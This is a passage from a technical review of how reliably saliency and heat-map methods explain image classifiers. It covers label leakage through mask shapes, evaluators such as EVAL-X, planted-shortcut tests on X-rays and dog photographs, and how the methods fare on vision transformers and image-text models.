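Carter and colleagues conclude that such pixels contain real statistical patterns in the datasets, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole images. The fourth row of the table gives a reason to doubt this, where another network with the same architecture recognised only a quarter of the masked images. It should have recognised more if the pixels contained general evidence about the label. Masked images are unlike its training data, which may explain part of the failure. But the networks trained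 on the selected pixels may also have learned to infer the original network's prediction from the pixels' positions, since the original network had the whole image as input when it determined which pixels to keep.

The result for random pixels doesn't have this problem, because random positions carry no information about the label. Its accuracy of 51.3% shows that 5% of the pixels can be quite informative, but much less informative than the selected pixels appeared to be.

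Carter and colleagues also made the networks less dependent on a few pixels. Averaging the outputs of several networks increased the number of pixels needed for a confident prediction, as did randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. Hiding pixels also raised ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

### When the shape of a mask gives away the label

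Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how easily such a code can arise. They studied L2X (Learning to Explain), a method that trains two networks together. The first takes the whole image as input and selects a few pixels, and the second predicts the label from those pixels. The method is meant to select pixels that have high mutual information with the label. With only one pixel selected from each MNIST digit, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy.

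The first network could recognise the digit and encode it in the position of the pixel it selects, for example by using one position for every 3 and another for every 7. The second network would then only have to learn which position stands for which digit, even though no single pixel shows which of the ten digits an image contains. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the position of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, far more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit.

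The same problem affects tests of ordinary heat maps, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. A common test removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new classifier on what is left. If its accuracy drops sharply, the map supposedly found the important pixels. Let $M$ be the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $X'$ the image after something has filled the gaps. The chain rule gives

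$$I(X';Y) = I(X';Y \mid M) + I(M;Y) - I(M;Y \mid X').$$

The test measures the left side, but it should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term subtracts whatever information the mask would add for someone who already had the filled image. If a constant colour fills the gaps, the mask is visible in the image, so this term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

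Suppose the label is whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect map marks the whole object, which is then removed. The hole still shows which side the object was on, so a new classifier can predict every label correctly. Under this test, the map would appear to have missed the important pixels.

To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from one of the eight map methods they tested, compared with 85% for a network trained on whole images. Mask shapes may therefore affect the results of retraining tests, including the one mentioned earlier, in which InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

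One remedy is to train the evaluating network on masks chosen independently of the image. Jethani and colleagues' evaluator, EVAL-X, trains on images with a random half of the pixels missing. It learns to estimate $p(y \mid x_R)$, the probability of a label given only a region, which can be used to calculate the region's own PMI. The table shows its results on MNIST, together with those of two other methods that select pixels. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, uses random masks to train its predictor.

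| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator almost never received fewer than 300 of the 784 pixels in training, so its result for a single pixel is an extrapolation. Still, one would expect accuracy close to guessing from a single pixel. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and L2X came last with 3.57.

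Rong and colleagues instead made the mask harder to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When missing pixels were filled with a constant value, the eight methods' rankings from removing the highest-scoring pixels first were unrelated to their rankings from removing the lowest-scoring first (correlation −0.01). The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so they dropped it, cutting the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about half a minute. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) gives the same explanation for why retraining on visibly masked images fails to measure the information lost.

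### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects

People often use heat maps to check whether a network relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this use of heat maps by marking the training images of one class with a shortcut, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the mark if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and as ignoring all the marks if this happened less than 10% of the time.

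They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. A value of 1 means the maps are identical, and values above 0.75 indicate high similarity. In each cell, the first number is for a network that relies on the tag and the second is for a network that ignores it.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
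|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps find the tag when the network relies on it, but they also tend to highlight it when the network doesn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag better for the network that ignored it than for the one that relied on it. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily conclude that a sound network uses a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Blur is harder for any heat map to reveal because it is a property of a large area, and a map shows only where evidence is.

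Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who had no warning about shortcuts and saw SmoothGrad maps gave the network without a shortcut a median rating of 4 and the network with one a median of 3. Those who saw only predictions gave both networks a median of 4. The maps made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the network with a shortcut. Among participants who had been warned, the only group to reject it used TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept chosen by the user.

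These experiments did not include CAM or any information-based map, so infoCAM or PMI maps might produce fewer false alarms. But no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. If a shortcut appears in 1% of images, someone who inspects maps of 100 random images has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Inspecting 300 reduces this to 5%, if the person recognises the shortcut when it appears.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut. This comparison shows that the explanations contain a useful signal, but not that a user would notice it. A hospital that has bought a single classifier, for example, usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

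Planted features are still one of the best ways to test maps, because the experimenter knows what the network relies on. They can also change the conclusion about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation tests depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both give maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify each. Guided backpropagation passed this test, as it highlighted the correct object for each trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. Such tests are limited because planted features are usually simpler and easier to separate than the features networks learn from ordinary photographs.

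### Vision transformers and image-text models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. A standard vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and predicts the label from an extra token that collects information from the others. Its logits are not averages over patches, so neither CAM nor infoCAM can split them exactly among the patches. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapted other methods to ViT-B/16, one such transformer, by discarding the extra token and arranging the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. It left out plain CAM because there was no direct way to extend it.

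*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods, divides them into four families, based on gradients, CAM, attention and perturbation, and points out that each family makes assumptions about a network's structure that newer transformers violate. A negative value can also mean different things in different maps. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which draws transformer maps with both positive and negative values, explains that a negative value only means that a tiny change in that direction would lower the label's score. In a PMI map, it means that replacing the patch raised the label's probability.

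Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, measured how well Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network and a transformer. They used the deletion test and its counterpart, the insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first and should give a high score. Grad-CAM scored 0.508 for insertion and 0.093 for deletion on ResNet-50, but 0.628 and 0.585 on ViT-B/16. On the transformer, the label's average probability was nearly the same whether the supposedly important pixels were present or missing. Transformers may cope better with missing patches, but that can't fully explain the result, because Sahar and colleagues' own variant of CAM scored 0.754 and 0.352 on the same network. They didn't test an information-based map, so their results don't show whether one would do better.

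Some evidence favours information-based maps for models that match images with text. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) reports that its method beat Grad-CAM, the earlier bottleneck method M2IB and several others on three datasets. The tests measured how masking an image or a caption according to its map changed the model's confidence that the two matched. M2IB chooses what to keep by its effect on that same match, so such tests favour it over Grad-CAM. They also don't plant a known feature, so they can't establish whether the maps identify what the model relies on.

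Other researchers limit information flow during training instead of measuring it afterwards. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) reports mostly small gains in how well standard maps match the object. On bird photographs, the average overlap for Grad-CAM rose from 36.3% to 36.4%. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) restricts how much information the patches of a vision transformer can exchange through attention. This could make it easier to tell which patch a piece of evidence came from.

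*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another transformer built to show the contribution of each patch. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as they should. But as with CAPE, the maps explain only the network designed to produce them.
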